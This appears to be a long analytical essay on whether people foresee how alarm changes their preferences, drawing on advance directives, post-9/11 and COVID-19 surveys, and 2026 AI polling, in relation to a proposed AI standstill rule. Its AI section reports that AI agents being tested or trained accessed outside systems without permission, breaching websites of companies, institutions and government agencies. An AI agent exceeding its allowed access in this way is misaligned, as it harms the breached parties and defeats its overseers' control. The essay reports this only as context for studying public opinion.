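### When a changed wish is not a mistake

A patient's knowledge and circumstances can change during an illness, as well as her emotions. She may learn that her cancer has spread or that a treatment she dreaded is bearable, or she may lose the husband who was going to care for her at home. If she then asks for different treatment, she might be responding sensibly to facts she didn't have when she wrote her directive. She might even have predicted correctly what she would want if things had turned out as she expected.

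The review by Murali and colleagues included four studies that examined how well patients understood their prognosis. In three of them, patients with an inaccurate understanding were more likely to change their preferences, and in one of these three the change was towards more aggressive care. The review doesn't show whether these changes came from the misunderstanding, from its correction, or from fear that made bad news hard to take in.

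To isolate an empathy gap, researchers would need patients' earlier predictions of what they would choose in a precisely described illness, with no new information in between. In most studies of advance directives, researchers ask patients for their preferences on each occasion but never ask them to predict their later choices. These studies provide good evidence that preferences sometimes change, but little evidence about whether patients expected the change.

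Living wills are especially hard to check against what patients later want, because they normally take effect when the patient is too ill to be interviewed. Follow-up studies include only people who can still answer questions. Researchers could ask relatives instead, but relatives' own preferences influence their answers. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* (Maksimovic, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Nicholas and colleagues (2024) in which people made end-of-life decisions for others. Participants were less likely to choose life-sustaining treatment for a person with dementia, and tended to ignore that person's preference for it. When the person's wishes were unclear, participants often followed their own.

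Maksimovic and colleagues reviewed 62 studies and treat the empathy gap as one of six concepts that help explain why advance care planning works in some cases and not in others. The six also include uncertainty and unequal access to information. A patient facing all of these could change her mind for several reasons.

### From one patient to a whole electorate

The standstill rule resembles a self-binding directive in several ways. People agree to it in a calm period, someone else decides when the trigger has occurred, and it is most likely to matter when they object to it. Both can also become out of date. The differences are larger:

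| | Self-binding directive | Standstill rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the trigger | Often several earlier episodes | None |
| What the trigger establishes | The person can no longer make this decision | An AI system poses a specified danger |
| New information on the day | Often little, if the illness follows its usual course | Probably a great deal |
| Who can judge it afterwards | The person who wrote it | Millions of people, who may disagree |
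| Who has agreed to it | The person whom clinicians will treat | Some of the people whom it affects |

Supporters of self-binding directives mostly justified them by saying that illness distorts their thinking, and clinicians can assess whether someone has lost the capacity to decide. Nobody makes that assessment of voters, and the evaluator's certificate is a finding about an AI system that doesn't show whether voters are thinking clearly. Some of them may be panicking, but others will have read the findings carefully and concluded that 90 days is too long or too short. The argument for overruling a person in a psychotic episode doesn't apply to these careful readers.

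A law also binds people who voted against it or could not vote, so "self-binding" is a poor description of what a majority does when it passes one. A woman who signs a directive gives instructions about her own treatment, and only she can say later whether she is glad she did. Even in medicine, where both the earlier and later wishes belong to one patient, scholars such as Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagree about how much authority the earlier wishes should have. Under the standstill rule, the engineer who loses three months' pay may have voted against it, and the apprentice who loses her first job may have been too young to vote. People in other countries had no vote, though the AI system might harm them or discover medicines that could help them.

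## Public preferences before, during and after collective threats

If some voters underestimate how much they will want a halt in an emergency and others overestimate it, their errors could cancel out in the final count. The errors are less likely to cancel out if the same news frightens everyone at the same time. Most of the evidence on how shared shocks affect policy preferences comes from surveys taken after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

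### Fear and anger after September 11

In November 2001, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008) quotes her account of the pilot tests, in which the team selected real news clips about the September 11 attacks that made people afraid and others that made them angry. Participants in the experiment then saw one kind or the other, estimated the risks of terrorism over the coming year and gave their views on government policy.

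*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reported that fear raised people's estimates of risk and led them to plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The same pattern held for the fear and anger people already felt. Men gave lower risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened people did, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

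Because participants were randomly assigned to the clips, the groups should have had similar politics and similar knowledge of the facts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that emotion itself can change how people judge a threat. It doesn't show how far participants' views had changed since before the attacks, because nobody had asked them then.

The sample rated the danger far too high. People put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). Even the lower figure would have required attacks that affected about 57 million people. The two figures are also inconsistent, because the average risk in a representative sample should equal the average American's risk. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity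 to the World Trade Center*, found that estimates of terror risks depended on whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center. Estimates of routine risks, such as violent crime, did not, so the attacks hadn't simply made people near New York more pessimistic in general.

Fear and anger again had opposite effects on risk judgments about a year later, when the same team questioned people from the sample a second time. This replication is useful, but it involved the same researchers, country and attacks. Van Boven and colleagues found no significant difference between frightened and angry students in their dancing experiment, although they measured willingness to perform rather than judgments of risk. It would be premature to assume that fear and anger would have opposite effects on opinion about a different kind of threat.

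### Forgetting what one thought before

The second round of questions, whose results appeared in 2005, let the researchers compare people's 2001 forecasts with their later judgments and with the forecasts they remembered making. People's judgments had changed over the year, but they didn't recognise the change. They showed hindsight bias, misremembering their earlier expectations in light of what they now knew. Getting them to relive the emotions of 2001 didn't reduce the error.

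Drawing on this research, lead author Baruch Fischhoff warned that people who let themselves be angered may exaggerate the chances that anti-terror programmes will succeed. He also warned that anyone judging a past decision should consult historical records rather than their own memory (both quoted in Medical News Today, 2005).

More than half of the people Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2004) surveyed for *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism* said that their estimates of terrorist risk had not risen after the September 11 attacks. A few may have expected something similar all along, but most had probably forgotten how low their earlier estimates were.

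A legislature can't find out whether a scare has changed the public's mind just by asking people afterwards, because someone who supports a much stricter standstill after the certificate may sincerely say that she always supported it.

### Civil liberties and security after 2001

Since the 1990s, pollsters have asked Americans whether the average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The political scientist Darren Davis compiled the early figures below in his book *Negative Liberty*, and the later ones come from the Pew Research Center.

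| When | Said it was necessary | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | 53% | Oklahoma City bombing |
| March 1996 | 32% | |
| April 1997 | 32% | |
| Autumn 2001 | 55% | September 11 attacks |
| January 2007 | 40% | |
| 2009 | 27% | |

The share twice rose above half and later fell back to about its level in the quiet years. Davis left out people with no opinion. Leaving them out for 2009 too would give 29%, close to the 32% of 1997. The two declines differed greatly in speed. After the 1995 bombing, the share fell by 21 points within a year, though two polling organisations took those surveys. After 2001, it took more than five years to fall by 15 points.

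A second question in Davis's compilation is closer to a conditional commitment. Pollsters asked people whether they would accept losing some of their liberties if fighting terrorism required it. In April 1995, 57% said yes, and in August 1996, 58% did. The second survey also followed a bombing, at the Atlanta Olympics, so it doesn't show what people thought in calm times. But the similar results are consistent with the idea that people change their minds more about whether a sacrifice is needed than about whether they would make it.

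In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) asked people to make a series of choices between protecting a liberty and gaining security. They conducted the first interviews from mid-November 2001 to mid-January 2002. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 84% of people were concerned about another attack. Even so, 55% chose civil liberties when asked in general terms. Only 10% would restrict non-violent protest and 35% would allow more wiretapping, but 72% would treat people as guilty because of their associations.

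These answers changed little afterwards. In the first wave of interviews, 61% of people chose civil liberties on a majority of the specific questions. The figure was much the same in early 2003 and rose to 65% in the second half of 2004. If people had mostly been answering out of fear, support for civil liberties should have risen more.

People who felt most threatened were more willing to give up liberties, but only if they trusted the government. In Davis's statistical model, people who were very concerned about another attack and always trusted the federal government chose civil liberties about 46% to 50% of the time, compared with 67% to 72% for people who felt no threat and never trusted it. On average, Black Americans chose civil liberties on 67% of questions, white Americans on 58% and Latinos on 54%.

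Trust was also falling. The share of Americans with a good deal of confidence in the government's ability to prevent further attacks was 66% in September 2001, and dropped by more than 20 points after January 2002. According to an Independent Institute review of Davis's book, the influence of falling trust is clearer in individuals' answers than in the overall trend. The researchers could follow individuals because they re-interviewed 679 of the original participants in 2003 (beSpacific, *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism*).

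### Feeling threatened and feeling anxious

Believing that an attack is likely and being anxious about it are different reactions. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) measured both in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*. They interviewed 1,549 adults by telephone, about 100 new people each week from October 2001 to early March 2002. While 86% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack on the country, only 18% said the September 11 attacks had shaken their sense of personal safety a great deal.

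Feeling threatened and feeling anxious had opposite effects on support for military action, which was 72% overall even if it meant heavy American casualties. For an otherwise average man with no party allegiance, the probability of support was 21 percentage points higher if his sense of threat was high rather than low, and 14 points lower if his anxiety was high rather than low. Huddy and colleagues think that anxious people wanted to avoid anything that might provoke another attack. Anxiety made almost no difference to support for placing Arabs and Arab Americans under special surveillance, which would not have felt risky to most people, while a sense of threat raised support by 23 points.

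Perceived threat and anxiety both faded slightly until the New Year and then levelled off, but support for national security policies didn't change over the five months. For military action, this could be because the fall in perceived threat reduced support while the similar fall in anxiety raised it by nearly the same amount. People may also have simply kept the opinions they formed in the autumn.

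Anxious people watched slightly more television news than others but knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden. That fits the idea that anxiety makes new information harder to take in, although people who knew less may have been more anxious for other reasons.

### Civil liberties during COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could follow a threat as it rose and fell at different times in different places. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) collected about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*. Their weekly survey ran from the end of March 2020 until January 2021. At the start of the pandemic, 77% of people on average said they were willing to sacrifice civil liberties.

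By mid-June 2020, people's willingness to sacrifice their own rights had fallen by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question that about three-quarters of people answer yes, that is a drop of roughly 9 percentage points in 11 weeks. Cases and health worries were also falling, but governments were changing their policies at the same time, so the researchers used two methods to isolate the effect of worry.

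In the first, they looked at whether people's answers changed when more people than usual were dying of COVID-19 in their region that week, after allowing for lockdowns and other policies. In the second, a separate survey, they showed half of the participants screens that explained exponential growth and included photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. They then estimated how much an increase of one standard deviation in worry about health would raise people's willingness to make four concessions:

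| Concession | Willing, in the weekly survey | Rise estimated from local deaths | Rise estimated from the screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one's own rights | 75% | 10.5 points | 16.0 points |
| Let the government control the media | 61% | 17.4 points | 21.1 points |
| Relax privacy protections | 57% | 12.9 points | 20.3 points |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 57% | 22.9 points | 13.8 points |

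These effects are large, but they are for a one-standard-deviation rise in worry, and neither method raised worry by nearly that much. The screens raised it by about 0.13 standard deviations, so people who saw them were only about 2 points more willing to sacrifice their own rights (0.13 × 16). A large rise in local deaths changed the answer by less than 1 point. The figures in the table are therefore extrapolated from small differences in worry, and would be wrong if larger increases did not have proportionally larger effects.

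Poorer people, people without a degree and Black Americans were less willing than others to give up rights. The gap between the lowest and highest income quarters was 14 points. But people with low incomes or no degree became more willing as their health worries grew, which narrowed their gap with the others. Worry also changed women's answers more than men's. Greater worry had no detectable effect on willingness to accept limits on movement.

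Alsan and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. Person *i* is willing to give up liberty *j* if the risk she perceives, *R*, is greater than *c*, the level at which she would find the sacrifice worthwhile. The share of people who are willing is the probability that *R* > *c*. Suppose a woman would accept phone tracking if she expected more than 1,000 deaths in her region. If the news raises her estimate from 500 to 2,000, she will accept tracking although *c* is still 1,000. If fear lowers *c* to 400, her preferences have changed.

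The researchers didn't try to separate these possibilities. They asked how many lives a tracking policy would have to save out of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19, and people who were more worried set a lower minimum. They may have had a lower *c*, or they may have expected more deaths. Someone who wants tracking to save at least 500 people will answer 50 out of 100 if she expects 1,000 deaths, and 25 if she expects 2,000.

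### Why individual errors may not cancel

Suppose 10,000 voters each mispredict how much they will be willing to pay each month for a standstill once they are alarmed. If their errors are independent and typically about $30, the average prediction will be off by about $30 ÷ √10,000, or 30 cents. But if every voter also underestimates the figure by $32, as the invented voter did when she predicted $68 and later was willing to pay $100, the average will be about $32 too low, however many people vote. If all the voters were exactly like her and the standstill cost $80 a month, they would all reject the rule and later wish they had passed it.

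A public shock can create a shared error because it changes many people's state of mind at once. Leaders and news organisations can then intensify that change. Davis points out that a government can hardly tell people to be vigilant without making them feel more vulnerable, even if it doesn't want to frighten them. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that people's budget priorities before a perceived attack, and the blame they assigned after it, depended on how severe and upsetting it was but hardly at all on how likely it had been. Officials who expect to be blamed in this way have good reason to spend money on vivid but improbable dangers.

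According to Syracuse University, people who are anxious about an issue look for information partly to calm themselves, but they tend to seek out and remember threatening stories. Albertson and Gadarian, in *Anxious Politics*, report a similar pattern across public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change. In their studies, anxiety also made people support protective policies more and could make them trust government more, which left them open to manipulation.

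People can react to a shared shock with different emotions, however. Fear and anger had opposite effects on risk estimates in Lerner's experiment, and perceived threat and anxiety had opposite effects on support for war. On questions like these, errors could partly cancel out in a population with a suitable mix of feelings. They are less likely to cancel out on a policy such as surveillance, because people who feel threatened want more of it and anxious people don't want less.

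### People who don't move and people who follow their party

*The political consequences of perceived threat and felt insecurity*, which uses the same 1,549 interviews as Huddy and colleagues, reports that most Americans felt secure even after September 11. A year after the attacks, Gallup found that most of the changes in public attitudes had largely subsided. The exceptions were attitudes to immigration, President Bush and, to a lesser degree, the Republican Party. Pew Research Center's *One Year Later* put Bush's approval rating at 60%, nine points above its level before the attacks, but Pew thought the attacks had had a lasting effect on views about public policy.

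Support for a measure may also outlast the belief that made it seem necessary. Between 2007 and 2009, the share of Americans who thought giving up civil liberties was necessary fell from 40% to 27%. Brooks and Manza found that support for profiling at airports declined only modestly over the same two years. Once a government has introduced a measure, people may get used to it and stop asking whether they still need it, so a legislature that waits for public demand before ending an emergency rule could wait a long time.

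A finding of danger triggers the standstill rule before any disaster occurs, so the trigger might be more like a failed attack than a successful one. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory studies in which concern after failed attacks declined with time, much as it does after successful ones. People also came to think that the attempt had been further from succeeding than they first believed. By the tenth week of a halt, many voters might have decided that the evaluator's finding was never very serious.

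Some shifts in public preferences follow politics more closely than danger. The share of Republicans who thought it necessary to give up civil liberties fell from 51% in 2007 to 34% in 2009, a steeper drop than in the public as a whole. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the two surveys. Republicans may have become less afraid of terrorism, but they may also have become less willing to hand powers to a Democrat. In the COVID-19 surveys, supporters of the party in power were 4 points more willing to sacrifice rights than other people. But in the United States, Democrats were much more willing than Republicans even though a Republican was president for nearly all of that period, so trust in one's own party doesn't fully explain the differences.

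### Emotion, information and cues from leaders

Public opinion can change after a shock for at least three reasons. Fear or anger can alter what people want, people can learn something new about the danger from the event, and leaders can signal to their supporters which policy to back. Only the effect of emotion bears directly on the empathy gap, since a voter who responds to new evidence or follows her party's leader might have done the same when calm.

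Repeated polls can't show whether frightening pictures, new facts or presidential speeches changed public preferences after a major attack, because all three arrive on the same day. Surveying the same people each time shows whose preferences changed, but not what caused the change.

Experiments can vary one cause while holding the others steady. Lerner's experiment comes closest to this for emotion, since all of her participants already knew about the attacks and both sets of clips dealt with them. But the clips differed in content as well as in the feelings they aroused, so some of their effect might have come from what people learned or were reminded of.

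In *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies*, Malhotra and Popp (2012) changed how likely people thought another attack was and then measured their support for anti-terrorism policies. This separates the effect of information from that of fear better than the COVID-19 screens do, because photographs of overwhelmed hospitals both inform and frighten people. Even a bare probability can be frightening, so researchers would also need to measure participants' fear.

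Information can reduce support for emergency powers as well as increase it. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told some of their 8,206 participants in five Western democracies about restrictions that China and South Korea had used against COVID-19. These participants became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently. Voters' support could therefore move in opposite directions during the same crisis, depending on whether they read about the danger or about abuses of emergency powers.

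To isolate the effect of leaders, researchers would have to give everyone the same report and vary only which of two politicians endorsed the response. They could combine this with a calm or frightening film and a high or low estimate of the danger, making eight groups. For the standstill rule, the experiment could show whether support depended on the evaluator's finding or on which party welcomed it first.

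### Few people had predicted their later views

Nearly all of this research measures changes in preferences, and very little tests whether people foresee them. Lerner's participants made forecasts about terrorist attacks rather than their own future opinions, and the country was already alarmed when they made them. *United States Public Response to Terrorism* is unusual because it compares national surveys from 1995 and 1997 with one taken just after the September 11 attacks and a follow-up in 2002. But a poll taken in a quiet year only shows what people wanted then, and they may have known that they would want something else after an attack.

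Some respondents probably didn't know what they wanted. Fischhoff, writing about terrorism, argues that people struggle to predict their responses to events they have never experienced, and that in many novel situations they don't really know what they want. If so, some of the difference between calm and alarmed answers reflects the lack of a settled preference rather than a failure to predict one.

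Polls on civil liberties have so far been unable to show whether a majority foresaw its own change of mind after a disaster. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in a quiet year which policies they favour now and which they expect to favour if a specified disaster happens, then ask the same people the same questions after the event. They would have to record the first answers, because people remember their earlier views poorly. Nobody knows which disaster will come, so the survey would have to cover several and be repeated every year or two as public attitudes shifted. It would be expensive, and most of the predictions would never be tested.

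## Public attitudes and commitments on AI when alarming events came

Between July and September 2026, it emerged that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had accessed outside computer systems without permission while companies were testing or training them. The agents breached websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies, as Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*.

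These incidents are the closest thing so far to a natural test of how opinion on AI changes when people are alarmed. Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years, so a few could repeat an old question after the news broke.

It is a rough test, though. A single official finding triggers the standstill rule, whereas this news came out over three months and partly from the companies themselves. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic also publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Industry leaders called for a slowdown, and President Trump dismissed the idea. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of the companies' calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Any change in opinion could therefore have come from fear, new information or people following their leaders.

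### Questions asked before and after the incidents

The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked adults three times whether they expected AI to do more good or more harm in their daily lives. The first two rows below are from the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the last is from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

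| Survey | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Expectations of harm rose by 11 points in the year before the incidents and then stayed about the same. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March and 1,202 in September, so the true change between the two polls could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. That range allows for a small increase but rules out a surge like the one after the September 11 attacks.

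The question measures alarm about agents that escape control only roughly, because someone could find the news frightening and still expect AI to be useful at work. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked about the danger more directly. In early October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The earlier poll surveyed 4,446 adults, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The two polls were almost 14 months apart, so worry could have fallen during the winter and climbed back after July without the change appearing in either one.

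Answers to another Reuters/Ipsos question did change. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. This suggests people were at least slightly more negative than before the incidents, but a 3-point rise could easily be chance in a poll of 1,277 people, and the August poll already came after the first disclosures.

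The polling company YouGov reported bigger changes in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18–21 September, and in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

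Those three years also included a change of president and the spread of AI into offices and schools, so the incidents may have had little to do with the liberals' growing concern. The national average alone would be misleading, because nearly all of the movement was among liberals. The split also fits the idea that people follow their leaders, since the president who dismissed calls for a slowdown is a Republican. But conservatives had not become less worried, as they might have if they were simply copying him.

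The largest change in Quinnipiac's polls over the period of the incidents was in opposition to a new AI data centre in the respondent's own area, which rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to 최's Korean news report *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The rise is probably more than chance. The report links local resistance to electricity prices and fears about jobs, which have nothing to do with escaped agents. People may also have opposed data centres out of general unease, because these were the part of the industry they could hope to block, but we can't tell from the poll whether they did.

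### Surveys that finished too early

Several of the best surveys of 2026 finished before people had heard of the incidents, according to the dates given in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. It published the results on 16 September, when newspapers were full of warnings about AI, so a reader could easily have mistaken the responses for a reaction to the news.

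Gallup's survey with Bentley University was even earlier, on 4–11 May. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. But the overall share had been 40% in 2023, so it fell 9 points and then rose 8 without any incident of this kind. A similar swing in a later survey, after the summer of 2026, wouldn't by itself establish that the agents caused it.

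The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came closest to measuring the change. It asked about 1,300 people the same core questions in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second wave ended just as the first incident became public, so almost everyone in it answered in the weeks before the news. That would make it an unusually good baseline for another wave with unchanged questions.

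The share telling Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Both polls came before the incidents, so the increase can't be a response to them. By September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The 74% and 86% figures can't be read as a trend, because a person can think the government is doing too little and still dislike a particular rule.

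### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Opinion on the pace of AI development is even harder to follow over time. In May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast in a poll by The Economist and YouGov, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said it was developing too fast in a late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The pollsters used different samples and questions, which could account for the entire 7-point gap, so the lower figure doesn't show that the incidents reassured people.

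Four polls taken between 13 and 28 September show how much people's answers depend on the choice they are offered. The first poll below was for Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports its results.

| Poll | Dates in September | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | Pausing development or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | Slowing down as a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
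| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Nearly half of the public supported a pause in one poll, but fewer than a third chose to stop in another poll that also offered slowing down. The polls were only 11 days apart, so the public probably didn't change its mind between them. Some people who want caution will choose a pause over carrying on, but prefer a milder option when there is one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

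The options a poll offers affect what it can show about whether voters would keep the standstill rule. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose stopping until safety can be evaluated, which is fairly close to the rule. But if a legislature voted only on whether to keep or repeal the rule, the choice put to voters would be more like Politico's, and support might be much higher. Adding the option "shorten it to 30 days" to a poll could make the same voters seem less supportive. We need to know that two polls offered the same choice before we treat a difference between one taken in a calm period and one taken in a period of alarm as an empathy gap.

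A middle option has a similar effect. In March, Quinnipiac made people choose between more good and more harm, and 55% expected more harm. Six weeks later, Gallup also let people say that AI does equal amounts of both. Just over half chose that option, and 39% said more harm. A graph combining the two polls would make it look as if 16% of the country had become more optimistic in six weeks, which is implausible.

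Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser leaves out polls that use panels anyone can join, and gives an example of how they can go wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked people it had recruited at random, the figure was 3%.

### Why opinion may have held steady

People may have paid attention to the incidents even though their answers held steady. Many may have already expected something of the kind. Someone who told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good had another reason to think so after the news in July, but no stronger answer to give. The question records only changes from one side to the other, so it can't show when a mild worry has become a serious one.

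Another possible explanation is that few people were ever in a hot state. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Those figures are high, but they measure beliefs about a danger, which people can hold without feeling afraid. After September 11, far more Americans were concerned about another attack than felt much less safe themselves.

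The incidents were also not very vivid. There is little for television to film in an intrusion into a company's computers, and most people had no connection to the targets. In late September, even after a summer of news about agents, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, an older and more familiar fear, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Without an earlier poll, we can't tell whether the 33% was an increase.

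Jobs may have mattered more to many people than either. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than thought it could get out of control. This worry was growing before the incidents. The share telling Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and described driverless trucks running day and night up and down Interstate 35. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but for someone like him, a certificate about a dangerous AI system would concern a secondary worry.

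None of these questions shows whether people foresaw their own reaction, because none is about what they expect to want after an incident. The questions are about what AI will do or whether it is moving too fast. Quinnipiac also draws a new sample for each poll, so one person's answers in March and September can't be compared.

### Describing an accident to people who are calm

Researchers can use survey experiments to ask people about an AI accident before one happens. They describe an accident to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then ask everyone which policies they support. If the groups are large enough, any difference between their answers should come from the description. This is a good way to find out how people respond to particular information, such as whether the accident killed anyone or whether a foreign company caused it.

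Describing a hypothetical accident to people is a weaker way to find out what they will want when they are frightened. A participant knows that the accident hasn't happened and that her children are safe. She has to imagine an alarming day and predict what she would support, and the cold-to-hot gap distorts that prediction. The students who imagined dancing in front of their class also had a clear description of what would happen, but they still overestimated their willingness several times over.

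Descriptions of real dangers can have weak effects too. The COVID-19 screens that Alsan and colleagues used raised people's worry only slightly, even during an epidemic. A paragraph about an imaginary laboratory is unlikely to have a much larger effect.

An experiment that describes an AI accident and then asks participants whether they support a halt could understate or overstate the support a real accident would produce. The description causes less fear than a real emergency would, which could lower support. But participants also think about almost nothing but the accident for a minute or two and then answer at once, which could raise it. During a real emergency, they might hear the news on the way to work and think about it on and off for a week, while also worrying about a sick parent and an electricity bill. The experiment can't show which of these two errors is larger.

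Most Americans only read or heard about the incidents of 2026. They knew the news was true and heard it repeatedly, so it could affect them more than an invented story would. But someone reading on her phone about a hacked company is still more like a participant in a survey experiment than a student who has to get up and dance. If the incidents hardly changed opinion, that may be better evidence about the effect of news than about the effect of alarm.

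A pollster could learn more by combining the two methods. Suppose that in May 2026 a panel had read a description of agents breaking into outside systems and said what they would want done. When agents really did this, the pollster could have asked the same people again. The empathy gap would not explain all of the difference between the two answers, since the real events came with details and arguments that the description lacked. But the difference would show how far people's responses to an imagined accident were from their responses to a real one.

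### What the companies did

Companies had made commitments too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was conditional, much like the standstill rule, but the company could revise it alone. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, five months before the first disclosures. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

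The summer's incidents can't explain that decision, because they hadn't happened yet. Competition is the more likely reason. The new condition resembles the case of the hypothetical voter who expects to fear AI but ends up fearing the rival instead. Anthropic may have underestimated how much it would mind falling behind, or it may have learned something about its rivals that it couldn't have known when it made the pledge. Only the first would be a mistake in predicting its own preferences.

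Anthropic's pledge to pause also shared a weakness with loss limits that gamblers could override. Those limits reassured gamblers at the start but seldom stopped them. A company's limit on itself may also reassure outsiders, so a citizen who believed that Anthropic would pause might have seen less need for a law.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public.

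These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept a costly delay during an alarm, but not whether it would have kept a promise to do so. OpenAI chose how long the August pause lasted, and it will judge for itself when the September condition has been met. Under the standstill rule, an outside evaluator would decide when a halt began, and the halt would last a fixed 90 days, which is harder to accept than a pause whose length the company chooses.

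The decisions are also weak evidence of what citizens wanted. A company has customers, investors, lawyers and rivals to consider, and the public may not trust its judgment anyway. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge was not a change of mind by voters, and OpenAI was not carrying out a public decision when it paused.

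### Rules that Congress had not written

The incidents could directly test a rule like the standstill only if a legislature or electorate had approved it beforehand. In early October, CNA reported that Congress had so far failed to agree on legislation to set guardrails on AI, so there was no federal halt of that kind for the incidents to trigger.

In the last week of September, six leading companies accepted a set of voluntary safety principles at the White House, which included working with independent auditors. The agreement stated no consequences for companies that didn't comply. A day later, Quinnipiac published a poll that found 86% support for mandatory standards, which suggests that many people wanted something firmer. Quinnipiac had finished interviewing two days before the agreement, so the poll doesn't measure reactions to it.

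Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much stricter law that month, a ban on developing artificial superintelligence. He was responding to the alarm, and people had not approved the rule beforehand while calm. Congress was unlikely to act quickly on his bill or a milder one, because the House of Representatives was away until after the elections of 3 November. Any measure people wanted in September would have to keep their support for at least several weeks before members could vote on it.

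Low trust also makes it harder to predict which rule an alarmed public would support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. After September 11, people who felt threatened gave up liberties more readily if they trusted the government. A frightened voter in 2026 might want a halt but object to every institution that could impose one. Still, most people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards.

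### New demands or fading alarm

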